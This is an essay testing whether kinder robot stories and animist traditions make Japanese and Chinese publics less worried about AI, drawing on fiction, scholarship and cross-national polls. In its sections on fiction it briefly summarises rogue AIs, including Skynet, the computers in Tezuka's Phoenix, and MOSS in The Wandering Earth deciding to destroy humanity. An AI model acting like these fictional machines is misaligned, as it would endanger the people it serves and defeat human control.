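# Do benevolent-robot stories make Japanese and Chinese publics less worried about AI risk?

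## What is the claim, and what stories does it rest on?

The cultural-narrative thesis is that people in Japan and China worry less about artificial intelligence than Westerners do because they grew up with kinder stories about machines, or with religious traditions that make such stories seem natural. The usual examples are two fictional robots, Astro Boy and the Terminator. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that Osamu Tezuka drew from 1952 to 1968, is a kind-hearted, atomic-powered robot child who goes to school and saves the Earth. The Terminator, from James Cameron's 1984 film, is a killer in human form that works for Skynet, a military computer network at war with humanity. The blurb for Curio's *Most westerners distrust robots*, the audio version of a newspaper column, reads, "Where westerners see the Terminator, the Japanese see Astro Boy." In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science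 Amanda Rees makes the same contrast between a mistrustful Anglo-American culture and a more welcoming China, Japan and South Korea. She lists culture, politics, industry, history and religion as possible explanations.

The thesis needs three things to be true, and each could fail on its own:

1. Japanese and Chinese stories present artificial beings as more benevolent than Western stories do.
2. Japanese and Chinese people are in fact less worried about AI.
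3. The difference in stories, or in the traditions behind them, causes the difference in worry.

"Worry about AI" also covers several different feelings. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future. A person can dismiss that risk and still feel nervous about AI products, fear losing their job, or distrust the companies that build the technology. *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* (2026), by the analyst Selina Xu in The Ideas Letter, describes two complaints that don't imply any view about existential risk. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested in 2024 against driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu, writing that they were "on the brink of extinction", by which they meant the end of street-hailed taxis. In the United States, Xu notes, many people blame the "tech oligarchs" behind AI.

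The slogan about the two robots blurs this distinction. *The Terminator* is about extinction, while *Astro Boy* is about whether a robot can belong to a family and a society. Someone could finish Tezuka's comic feeling warmly toward household robots without having formed any opinion about superintelligent software.

### Stories or religion?

In English the argument goes back at least to Frederik Schodt, an American interpreter who later translated *Astro Boy*. The cover of Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) advertised an explanation of why the Japanese are "so comfortable around robots", at a time when Japan led the world in using them. According to the blog New Savanna (2022), Schodt describes how factories held a Shinto ceremony to welcome early industrial robots to the assembly line. Those robots looked nothing like people, so the ceremony did not depend on their resembling Astro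 Boy. In a review of the book, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared Schodt's task to that of a reporter in the Age of Discovery, collecting visions shaped by religious, commercial and scientific motives. This comparison suggests that the book is more complicated than the slogan people now attach to its subject.

Later writers have taken the idea in two directions, one of which is about stories. ATR (2003), a Japanese research institute, wrote that most Japanese people have positive feelings toward humanoid robots "with the image of Atom in their minds" (Atom is Astro Boy's Japanese name). It also said that everyone who had read the comic had dreamed of having such a friend.

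The other version, which scholars often call techno-animism, holds that Shinto or Buddhist beliefs about spirit in objects make people readier to accept machines as companions. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in a 2006 article on "spiritual robots" that religion influences even what engineers choose to build. In his view, American researchers favor disembodied intelligence because they work in a Christian culture that looks forward to leaving the body behind. He argued that Japanese researchers favor humanoid machines that live among people because Shinto and Buddhist culture finds the sacred in the natural world, including in robots.

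Naho Kitano's *‘Rinri’*, an article of the same year, explained how such beliefs might work. In Japanese tradition, people first saw spirits in the sun, the moon, mountains and trees, and later in everyday tools. A tool's spirit comes alive when a person begins to use it, and in premodern Japan people often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of first use. People still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for burning, and some bring their cars at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid robot Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the success of the robot industry. Kitano connects animism to *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, which she explains as the reasonable way to keep human relationships orderly and harmonious. In her account, a robot that serves one owner for years acquires a spirit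 bound up with that owner, and through the owner it gains a place in the human order. She therefore expects Japanese society to accept intelligent robots easily.

Kitano warns that Japan is not uniform and that she uses "the West" only as a mirror for it. She also says that the spirit of a tool should not be confused with the independent robot minds of Western science fiction. This distinction matters for existential risk because, on her account, a robot has its identity only while its owner is using it. Her account therefore does not cover a system that has escaped its owner's control. She also measures nothing. She assumes that Japanese people accept robots and looks for the reason.

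The best-known statement of the religious version is probably *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018), which Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, wrote for *Wired* and the lab also published. Ito begins with television and mentions that the city of Niiza, near Tokyo, has entered Astro Boy in its register of residents. But he grants that the West has friendly robots too, such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, so he has to explain the difference another way. In Shinto, he writes, humans are not special and spirits live in everything, whereas Judeo-Christian thought sets humans apart from the rest of nature. He also argues that societies that held slaves on an industrial scale learned to fear revolt, and wonders whether that fear now contributes to the Western fear of robots. Oxford Political Review's *Robot Dialectics* (2019) repeats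 Ito's point about spirits and adds a Japanese aesthetic of impermanence that applies to robots and humans alike.

Ito's evidence is weak. He heard the Shinto argument in the late 1980s from a professor whose name he no longer remembers, and he calls Shinto Japan's official national religion, which it has not been since 1945. The argument from slavery is stronger, because the word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about manufactured workers who rise against their makers. But that would explain why Western authors write about revolts, and it wouldn't show that their audiences worry as a result.

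Even Astro Boy's admirers disagree about whether the comic made Japanese people feel warmly toward robots or became popular because they already did, and the answer matters in practice. Tezuka, in a remark that Ito quotes, credited the Japanese sense that everything, including insects and rocks, is "fused together", rather than his own comics. *Heart of Japanese Animation Beats in a Robot Boy*, a news report on a parade that fans held in Tokyo in April 2003 for the robot's fictional birthday, quoted two of the fans. Takao Imai, a 72-year-old lawyer dressed as Astro Boy's guardian, said that the Japanese love Astro Boy because they want to live alongside robots. The organizer, Moriyoshi Yoshizawa, said that the idea of living with robots comes from Astro Boy. The reporter wrote that Yoshizawa "agreed", but the two men disagreed about which came first. If Yoshizawa is right, Japanese people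 who read the comic should feel differently about robots from those who never did, and devoted foreign readers should feel some of the same warmth. Giving children other cartoons would change little if Imai is right, because the comic's popularity would be a result of the attitude and not its cause.

### How benevolent are Japan's robots?

The plot of *Astro Boy* is harsher than its reputation. Dr. Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident and builds a robot in the boy's likeness. When the robot fails to grow, Tenma sells him to a circus. In the 1963 television series, the robot reluctantly fights other robots there, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Astro Boy*. A law granting rights to robots eventually frees him, and a kinder scientist, Professor Ochanomizu, becomes his guardian and builds him a family. His troubles continue, and one police inspector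 suspects a robot whenever there is a crime. *About Tezuka Osamu*, on the artist's official website, uses the comic to illustrate discrimination, under the line "Astro Boy is just a robot!"

Many of Astro Boy's opponents are machines, some of them berserk and some with a grievance. Yatta-Tachi's *Introduction to Tetsuwan Atom (Astro Boy)* describes the Blue Knight, a robot who takes up arms against human cruelty and ends up fighting Astro Boy. Naoki Urasawa, who reworked one of the storylines as the murder mystery *Pluto*, told Popverse that people are wrong to think of Tezuka's work as light-hearted and that the stories are "very, very dark". Schodt told the Los Angeles Times, in *Astro Boy as role model*, that the original comics are much more sophisticated than the animated series. Television viewers may well have met a gentler Astro Boy than readers did. But anyone who followed the plots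 would have learned that robots can be persons, that people can wrong them, and that some robots are so dangerous that it takes a stronger robot to stop them.

Japanese fiction also has machines as frightening as Skynet. In the *Future* volume of Tezuka's series *Phoenix*, from the late 1960s, the computers that govern the last human cities fall out with one another and start a nuclear war that kills nearly everybody. In *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, giant fighting machines sometimes escape their pilots' control, and the human race is dissolved in the film that concludes the series. Ito cites *Evangelion* as the kind of anime that made children dream of becoming bionic superheroes, but it first aired in 1995, when he was 29, so he did not grow up with it. Even Doraemon, the robot cat from the future whom generations of Japanese children have loved, faces an invading robot army in a 1986 film.

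Western stories are just as mixed. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the same model of Terminator returns to protect a boy. Much of the novelist Isaac Asimov's robot fiction, from the 1940s on, is about machines with a built-in law against harming people, though KQED notes that the later film of *I, Robot* turned the material into a robot rebellion.

The largest attempt to compare such stories is Global AI Narratives, a project that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge ran from 2018 to 2022 with funding from DeepMind's ethics unit, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust. The researchers held workshops in the regions concerned, including one in Tokyo in September 2018 (*Global AI Narratives (CFI, University of Cambridge)*). The resulting book, *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023), has 25 chapters, arranged by region, which cover ancient philosophy,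 science fiction, visual art and policy documents.

Kanta Dihal, who led the project, says in Research Comms' *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal* that the greatest difference the team found was in Japan, where twentieth-century stories of AI were much more positive and more concerned with befriending machines. She names Doraemon and calls Astro Boy "very much the opposite of the Terminator". Asked whether such stories affect how societies respond to AI, she answers "absolutely". As support, she says that attitudes differ between countries and that an aging Japan wants care robots, but the demand for care robots is a cause unrelated to fiction.

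Dihal also reports a survey of the British public in which the most influential films were *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* Spielberg's film is about a robot boy whom a family takes in as a substitute for their son and then abandons, and who ends up in an arena where crowds watch robots being destroyed. *Astro Boy* has very nearly the same plot, so British viewers who name *A.I.* as an influence have met Tezuka's theme, though Spielberg's robot boy is not a happy hero like Astro Boy.

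The chapter on Japan in Oxford University Press' *Imagining AI*, by the anthropologists Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, is listed as "Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan: The Politics of Cultural Difference in Artificial Emotional ...". The subtitle suggests more caution about national differences than the interview shows. White and Katsuno had already questioned the contrast in an earlier article, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (2022).

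To settle whether Japanese stories portray kinder machines than Western ones, researchers would need to take a fair sample of both and have readers score each machine as friendly or hostile. A collection of essays by specialists on different regions cannot provide that evidence. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) came close to this method in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They worked with Japanese critics and writers to select 115 fictional AI systems, scored each on nine features and looked for clusters. They found four: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. But they mapped the machines on two dimensions, intelligence and humanity, so the result doesn't measure whether Japanese machines are kinder.

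"Benevolent" therefore describes Japan's most famous robots but not Japanese robot fiction as a whole. The difference from the West seems to be in which robots are most prominent. When a Japanese institute wanted a single robot to represent the national imagination, it chose Astro Boy, while a British or American writer would probably choose the Terminator. That difference could still matter, since most people remember a few vivid examples rather than the full range of stories.

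### China's stories are about the nation

China has no obvious counterpart to Astro Boy, and Xu, writing in The Ideas Letter, does not propose one. She instead contrasts Chinese science fiction about national progress with American stories of doom. She starts with Liang Qichao's unfinished 1902 novel, *The Future of New China*, in which foreign dignitaries gather in Nanjing in 2062 to celebrate a prosperous, democratic superpower, and a descendant of Confucius lectures to visitors from around the world who all understand Chinese. She argues that the same theme of China rising through technology continues in the internet epic *The Morning Star of Lingao*. Films of Liu Cixin's novels also celebrate large-scale engineering and organized effort in overcoming extinction. Americans picture a metal skeleton walking out of the flames, or the rogue AI of the latest *Mission: Impossible* films. Xu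 connects this difference to what people fear most deeply, which is losing human agency for the average American and deprivation for the average Chinese person.

Xu's argument is an essayist's reading of a few works, and it differs from the thesis about Astro Boy. The benevolent force in her examples is technology controlled by the nation, and friendly robots hardly appear. She also relies at least as heavily on memories of famine and of China's nineteenth-century defeats as on fiction. If those memories produced both the novels and the public mood, the novels themselves may have had little effect on that mood.

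Chinese writers who do write about AI are often uneasy about it. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* reports on a seminar that the institute held with the Cambridge project in November 2020. The scholar Wu Yan said that Chinese stories from before the reforms of the late 1970s tended to show robots and "electronic brains" as educational, obedient servants. From 1978 to 1983, writers began to ask what moral rules should bind such machines, and later generations worried about AI that hides its intentions or rebels. Recent stories often involve competition between humans and their successors, and are heavily influenced by the British television series *Black Mirror*. The novelist Baoshu said that strong AI can feel other-worldly and dreadful. Some stories have gentler machines. In Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy", one of two stories that Nummi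 (2022) examined in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, robots keep a depressed woman company. In *Artificial Gods*, a collection of 14 tales by 12 Chinese writers, AI can be either a powerful destroyer or an innocent creature, according to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*.

The seminar's writers disagreed about how distinctive Chinese science fiction is. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness", and Chen Qiufan said that a generation of Chinese authors had begun by imitating Western ones, but Baoshu saw many differences between Chinese and Western work.

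Older Chinese traditions are mixed as well. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes an earlier workshop where the philosopher Gai Fei argued that Chinese mythology often presents supernatural beings as benign and approachable, so people might see a superhuman machine as something to live with rather than a rival. Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, uses Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western colleagues. But according to a reply in Big Think, early practitioners of these schools often criticized machines. One example given at the workshop was the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who disapproved even of a device for drawing water from a well because he thought ingenious contraptions went with a scheming mind.

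The clearest counterexample to a benevolent Chinese tradition is the film series that Xu cites for its faith in engineering. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), humanity is moving the planet away from a dying sun. MOSS, the computer in command of a space station, calculates that it is rational to abandon the people on Earth. At the Berggruen Institute seminar, the writer Fei Dao raised this as a case of an AI whose values contradict those of the heroes. The prequel, *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), was one of the biggest Chinese films of its year, so a very large Chinese audience has seen a story about existential risk from AI in the strict sense. In a scene during the credits, MOSS reveals its part in the disasters that the characters have been fighting and announces that the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity.

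## Are the Japanese and Chinese publics less worried?

People in Japan and China are much less nervous about AI products than Americans are. In March and April 2026, the market research company Ipsos asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. In Japan 31% agreed, and in China 40% did, compared with 64% in the United States (Ipsos, 2026). But the results give little evidence that Japan and China share one attitude to AI, or that Western countries do.

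Ipsos asks about excitement in a separate question, so a person can be both nervous and excited. In China 83% of people were excited, and 85% thought that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The figures were 47% and 50% in Japan, and 33% and 38% in the US. Japan is therefore calm but unenthusiastic, and China is both more excited and more nervous. A year earlier Ipsos (2025) had called Japan "a bit of an outlier: neither excited nor nervous". Japan ranked 16th of 30 countries for excitement that year, just behind Poland and Italy, which is surprising if its people grew up wanting a robot friend.

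Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked a different question in its *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), which covered 25 countries but not China. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the results beside the Ipsos figures for nervousness.

| Country | Nervous about AI products (Ipsos, 2026) | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | More excited than concerned (Pew, 2025) |
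|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31% | 28% | 16% |
| China | 40% | not surveyed | not surveyed |
| South Korea | 40% | 16% | 22% |
| United States | 64% | 50% | 10% |
| Germany | 41% | 29% | 17% |
| Poland | 37% | 37% | 15% |
| Israel | 30% | 21% | 29% |

Japan's Pew results are almost identical to Germany's, with 55% of people in Japan and 53% in Germany saying they were equally concerned and excited about AI. The share of people who were mainly concerned was a little lower in Japan than the survey median of 34%, while the share who were mainly excited matched the median of 16% (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

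Israel and Poland don't fit the cultural-narrative thesis. Neither country has an equivalent of Astro Boy, yet Israelis are as calm as the Japanese in the Ipsos survey and more excited in Pew's, and Poles are slightly less nervous than the Chinese. If Judeo-Christian thought made people fear robots, as Joi Ito argues, Israelis and Poles should be nervous. Thailand doesn't fit either, because most people there are Buddhists, yet 61% told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous, nearly as many as in the United States, although 77% were excited.

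The sharpest divide is between English-speaking countries and nearly everyone else. In 2025 Ipsos found that 67% of people in Australia were nervous about AI, as were 64% in Canada, Ireland and the United States, and 61% in Britain, but only 50% in France, 46% in Germany and 44% in Italy. The polling company YouGov found the same pattern in *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. Germans and Italians have also seen *The Terminator*, so if Hollywood's killer robots make people nervous, the effect differs between audiences.

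Attitudes are also changing faster than childhood reading could explain. The share of Japanese people who were nervous about AI products rose from 23% in 2023 to 25% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, while the American share went from 63% to 64%. Japan is still well below the United States, but the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 33 in three years. Nervousness has also risen in China since 2025, while in the last year it fell by five points in Germany and three in Poland.

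### Was East Asia calm before ChatGPT?

The contrast with the United States predates today's chatbots. In 2021, Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), funded by Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. It asked them whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, 57% said "mostly help" and 13% "mostly harm", compared with 39% and 28% worldwide. No region was more optimistic, although optimists also outnumbered pessimists in every part of Europe and in Australia and New Zealand.

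The Ipsos results suggest a large difference between Japan and China, which a regional total can hide. The question was also about society over two decades, so someone could answer "mostly help" and still be nervous about using AI. This may be true of Australians, who leaned toward "help" in 2021 and are now among the most nervous people in the Ipsos survey, though their opinions may have changed once they had AI on their phones and in their offices.

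In the poll, 32% of people who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI mostly to help, compared with 48% of those who did not. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that religious feeling makes people more willing to accept machines. But it doesn't refute techno-animism, because many Japanese people visit shrines without thinking of themselves as religious, and the global figures combine very different faiths.

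Several surveys have found that people in China are optimistic about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78% of people in China and 35% in the United States saw more benefits than drawbacks. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the Chinese share had risen another nine points by 2025, based on data from Ipsos that may not appear in the company's own report. In a 47-country KPMG survey, 69% of people in China and 35% in the United States said the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, according to a New York Times article quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). The Chinese figure is lower than in the Ipsos surveys, possibly because KPMG asked about "risks" and Ipsos asked about "drawbacks", but the gap between the two countries is wide in both companies' results.

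The Japanese seem relaxed about AI compared with Americans, but pessimistic compared with people in China and South Korea, where 74% are excited about it. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, an article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, treats the Japanese attitude as a problem that needs a solution and connects it with economic insecurity.

### Extinction and loss of control

None of these surveys asked about existential risk, but a few others have.

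The best international comparison that includes Japan is the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Between October 9 and 13 of that year, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed 1,137 adults online in Japan and between 1,090 and 1,164 in each of eight other countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

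One question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. Japan was therefore somewhere between those two, and Germany, a Western country, was the least concerned on this question. South Korea was the most concerned, although Pew later found that it had the smallest share of mainly concerned people of any country in its survey. So a public can be relaxed about AI in daily life and still want its government to take extinction seriously.

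When Deltapoll asked whether AI has more risks or more benefits, the largest group in Japan chose risks, as it did in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, the largest group chose benefits. Yet in the same year, 52% of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that AI *products and services* had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37% of Americans. The two surveys used different samples and answer options, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if Japanese people were more comfortable with the AI they use than with AI as a whole.

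Two other answers look more favorable to the thesis. Only 59% of Japanese respondents agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety, the lowest share among the nine countries, compared with 76% in Britain and Singapore. Japan also had the lowest support for a government-backed institute to do this testing, at 51%, while Italy had the highest, at 65%. People who see little danger might well answer this way, but so might people who are reluctant to agree with any survey statement, a known problem with Japanese results.

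The most detailed evidence for China comes from students at its two leading universities. For *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University between April 18 and 20, 2024. They recruited through online forums that only current students can enter. Asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those of its makers) last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% of the students said they were worried that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% said they were not.

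Corvino and Li point out that American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities gave them a similar list. In the Western countries YouGov surveyed, only 9% to 16% of people put AI or robots among the three most likely causes, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. A ranking mostly shows that people everywhere fear nuclear war more, and someone could put AI last while thinking it quite likely to kill everyone.

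The 17% figure is better evidence of a difference. In an American poll from 2023 with similar wording, 17% of adults thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. But the American poll measured how likely people thought extinction was, while the Chinese one measured how worried they were, and people can think extinction is likely without worrying much about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If Corvino and Li had asked those voters how worried they were, the Americans might have seemed less worried.

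Several of the students' other answers complicate the picture of a carefree China:

- 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, but 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it.
- 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 43% opposed one. Between 51% and 61% of American adults had supported a pause in polls the year before.
- 61% did not believe that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.
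- 31% worried about how AI might affect their daily lives and 49% worried little or not at all. Of American adults who answered the same question, 72% worried little or not at all, so by this measure the Chinese students were the more worried group.

Corvino and Li asked the students which dangers of AI concerned them most. Existential risk received the second-most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. It fell to third, behind misinformation, when lower choices were also counted. Few students expected a catastrophe, but many considered it one of the more serious dangers.

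The students may also have been calm because they expected less of the technology. Half of them believed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, compared with 67% of American adults in the Rethink Priorities survey. A student who doubts that superhuman AI is coming has no reason to fear it, even if he has seen many films about hostile computers. The thesis is about people who can imagine such a machine and trust it, and the student survey doesn't separate them from the doubters. Its respondents are also a tiny elite, and AI has advanced a lot since they answered.

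Newer polls have not filled the gap. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan but not China. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, and that many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. It lists the publics of the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Germany, all Western, as the most negative about AI's effect on society. Japan's absence from that list weakly supports the thesis, although the measure covers every effect of AI on society and jobs were a large part of what people feared.

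### How much of the difference is in the polling?

Japanese people agree less often with survey statements of many kinds, which could make them look calm. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) charts agreement with eight statements about AI across more than 30 countries, and Japan is consistently among the lowest. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Japan had the smallest share of people who were nervous about AI products, but also the smallest shares who said they understood AI (41%) and who thought companies should have to disclose its use (66%). Pew found that 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in its 25 countries, so modesty may partly explain the 41%.

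Many Japanese respondents also give no opinion. When Ipsos asked about nervousness in 2025, 29% in Japan agreed, 54% disagreed and 17% did neither, compared with 8% who did neither in the United States and 4% in South Korea. Among respondents with an opinion, 35% were nervous in Japan, 42% in South Korea and 70% in the United States. Excluding those without an opinion therefore narrows Japan's gap with South Korea but hardly changes its gap with the United States. Japan also ranked in the middle on excitement, whereas a general reluctance to agree would have pushed it to the bottom. Response style probably exaggerates how calm the Japanese public is, but does not fully explain it.

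The results also depend on who is interviewed. Ipsos surveyed adults under 75 online in 2025, and about one person in six in Japan is 75 or older. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) uses nationally representative samples, with telephone interviews in Japan, which may partly explain why its Japanese results are less striking. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, adults over 50 were more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned about AI, and in about half of them, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned than people with more.

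The problem is probably worse for China. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies, such as KPMG's, can include too many young, urban and educated people, the groups Pew tends to find least concerned. But KPMG's academic partners found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. A poll that reached more Chinese villagers and pensioners might well find less optimism, but the drop would have to be very large to bring China down to the American level.

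Chinese respondents may also hide what they think. Corvino and Li collected answers anonymously, but students had to give a WeChat messaging ID to be paid, and the researchers accept that fear of the state could have led some to give the expected answer. They were most concerned about the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, where the results matched official preferences. Yet when students ranked the dangers of AI, their most common first choice was surveillance, which the Chinese government practices on one of the largest scales in the world. That is an unlikely choice for anyone giving only safe answers. Self-censorship may be stronger in a national poll, where respondents know less about who is asking, but no one has measured how much it adds to Chinese optimism.

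Zilan Qian, writing in Asterisk, raises a more basic objection that would hold even if every respondent were honest. A Chinese person may say AI is beneficial because they enjoy it, or because they believe it is inevitable and dread being left behind. Qian compares this with learning English, which people in China called beneficial because it stood for modernity and the future, even when they had little practical use for it. She connects this fear of being left behind to the mass layoffs of the 1990s. In one set of results she discusses, 95% of people were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs. She suggests this willingness could be a way of coping with the threat.

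Ipsos partly meets this objection by asking about nervousness separately. In China, 83% of people say they are excited and 40% say they are nervous, so some must be both. But Ipsos asks whether AI *products* make people nervous, and a worker who is happy with a chatbot but terrified of colleagues who use it better could truthfully say no. The polls that show Chinese enthusiasm most clearly are therefore weak evidence that Chinese people feel safe, and they contain almost nothing about whether ordinary people in China expect AI to remain under human control.

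## Do stories or traditions explain how people feel about robots and AI?

Several scholars who have studied Japanese robotics firsthand doubt that the Japanese have a special love of robots that needs explaining. They think engineers, companies and officials created and promoted much of the image of a robot-loving Japan.

Selma Šabanović, a researcher on human-robot interaction, interviewed and observed Japanese roboticists for *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014). She describes "repeated assembly", in which roboticists choose certain traditions, such as crafts, present their machines as continuing them, and then design new machines with those traditions in mind. One of her examples is Paro, a robot seal for comforting elderly people. If she is right, roboticists who say Japan's robots come from its culture are also promoting them. Tmsuk's visit to a shrine with its robot Kiyomori,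 for example, may have been good publicity as well as a religious custom.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson puts more weight on government and business. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), she examines Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that included a story about the Inobes, a fictional family living with a household robot in 2025. She argues that officials and companies promoted such robots as a way for an aging country to manage without large-scale immigration while keeping the traditional family intact.

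James Wright, also an anthropologist, did fieldwork for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) at a nursing home that was trying out Paro, Hug (a lifting machine) and Pepper (a humanoid that led exercise sessions). Staff gave up on Hug within days because it was cumbersome. They had to keep an eye on Paro because one resident kept trying to remove its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it. A staff member also had to stand beside Pepper and repeat its instructions. Wright's evidence is mainly about whether the robots were useful, though. People can like a robot that makes extra work, as the resident who wouldn't go to bed without Paro clearly did.

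The cultural-narrative thesis could still be right, because a promoted image can change how people feel. Children who saw friendly robots in comics, exhibitions and government brochures might grow up to like robots, regardless of who promoted them. In that case the thesis would be right about modern stories, even if it was wrong about ancient traditions. But Šabanović and Robertson mostly studied the people who produce the image, and finding out whether the public shares it requires asking the public.

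### Do Japanese people like robots more than Westerners do?

In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (2023), Yam, Tan and colleagues argue that history, religion and exposure to machines make Asians more accepting of them. However, they admit that studies comparing countries have found conflicting results.

Many of these studies use the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with 14 statements from 1 to 5. The statements are about interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots with emotions. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

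Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave the questionnaire to 467 people in seven countries. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, with an average score of 1.49. The British scored 1.67, the Japanese 1.75, the Dutch 2.05, the Germans 2.10 and the Chinese 2.17. The 21 Mexicans were far more negative, at 3.64.

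Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju overstate this result in *A study of individual differences in attitudes toward artificial intelligence* when they say it shows that the Japanese were the most negative of the seven groups. The Japanese were the most negative only on the statements about emotions. They did not differ significantly from the Americans on any of the three sets of statements, and they were significantly less negative than the Germans and the Chinese about interacting with robots. The result for China is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because Chinese participants were significantly more negative than Americans about both interaction and social influence.

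However, about half of the participants came from online communities for people interested in Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these members liked robots more than the other participants did. Members made up 60% of the Japanese sample and 63% of the American one, but only 38% of the German one, which may explain part of Germany's higher score.

Two comparisons of Japan and the United Kingdom, by overlapping teams, reached opposite results. In one, *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 335 people to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. In Japan 71% said something negative, compared with 48% in the UK. Japanese respondents were much more likely to mention effects on people's minds and social lives, such as laziness or unemployment. But when the researchers asked what robots should not do, 71% of British answers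 concerned work that needs human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, compared with 41% of Japanese answers. This fits the idea that Westerners are more protective of what they see as uniquely human.

In early 2014, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn surveyed 100 people each in Japan and the UK and found that the British felt clearly more negative about robots (*Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*). A survey company recruited the participants, half of them in their twenties and half in their fifties. In the earlier survey, people who had taken part in robot experiments had passed the British questionnaire on to friends and colleagues, so the British sample may have been unusually positive about robots. The second survey is therefore probably the fairer comparison, although it was small.

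The wording of the questions may also explain part of the conflict. Most NARS statements are complaints about robots, so people who are reluctant to agree with survey statements, as many Japanese respondents are, will seem friendly to robots. The statements about emotions are favorable, so there the same reluctance will look like hostility. The Japanese answers in Bartneck and colleagues' survey fit this pattern, being fairly friendly except on emotions. The Japanese were also the more critical group when Syrdal and colleagues gave people no statements to agree with.

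A Japanese-Dutch comparison fits the pattern less well. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, recruited 669 people for two experiments, but only 320 completed them. Japanese participants were warmer than Dutch participants about robots with emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance in both, and the average total scores in the second were almost identical (36.3 in Japan and 36.1 in the Netherlands). This is weak evidence that the Japanese are warmer toward robots in general.

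Diana and colleagues measured implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from reaction times, as well as explicit attitudes, which people report themselves. In the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort pictures of robots and humans, and good and bad words. If they are faster when robots and bad words share a key than when robots and good words do, researchers infer that they associate robots with bad things. Japanese and Dutch participants both showed a mild implicit preference for humans, with no significant difference between them. Dutch participants who reported more negative attitudes toward robots also tended to have a stronger implicit preference for humans, but the two measures were unrelated among Japanese participants.

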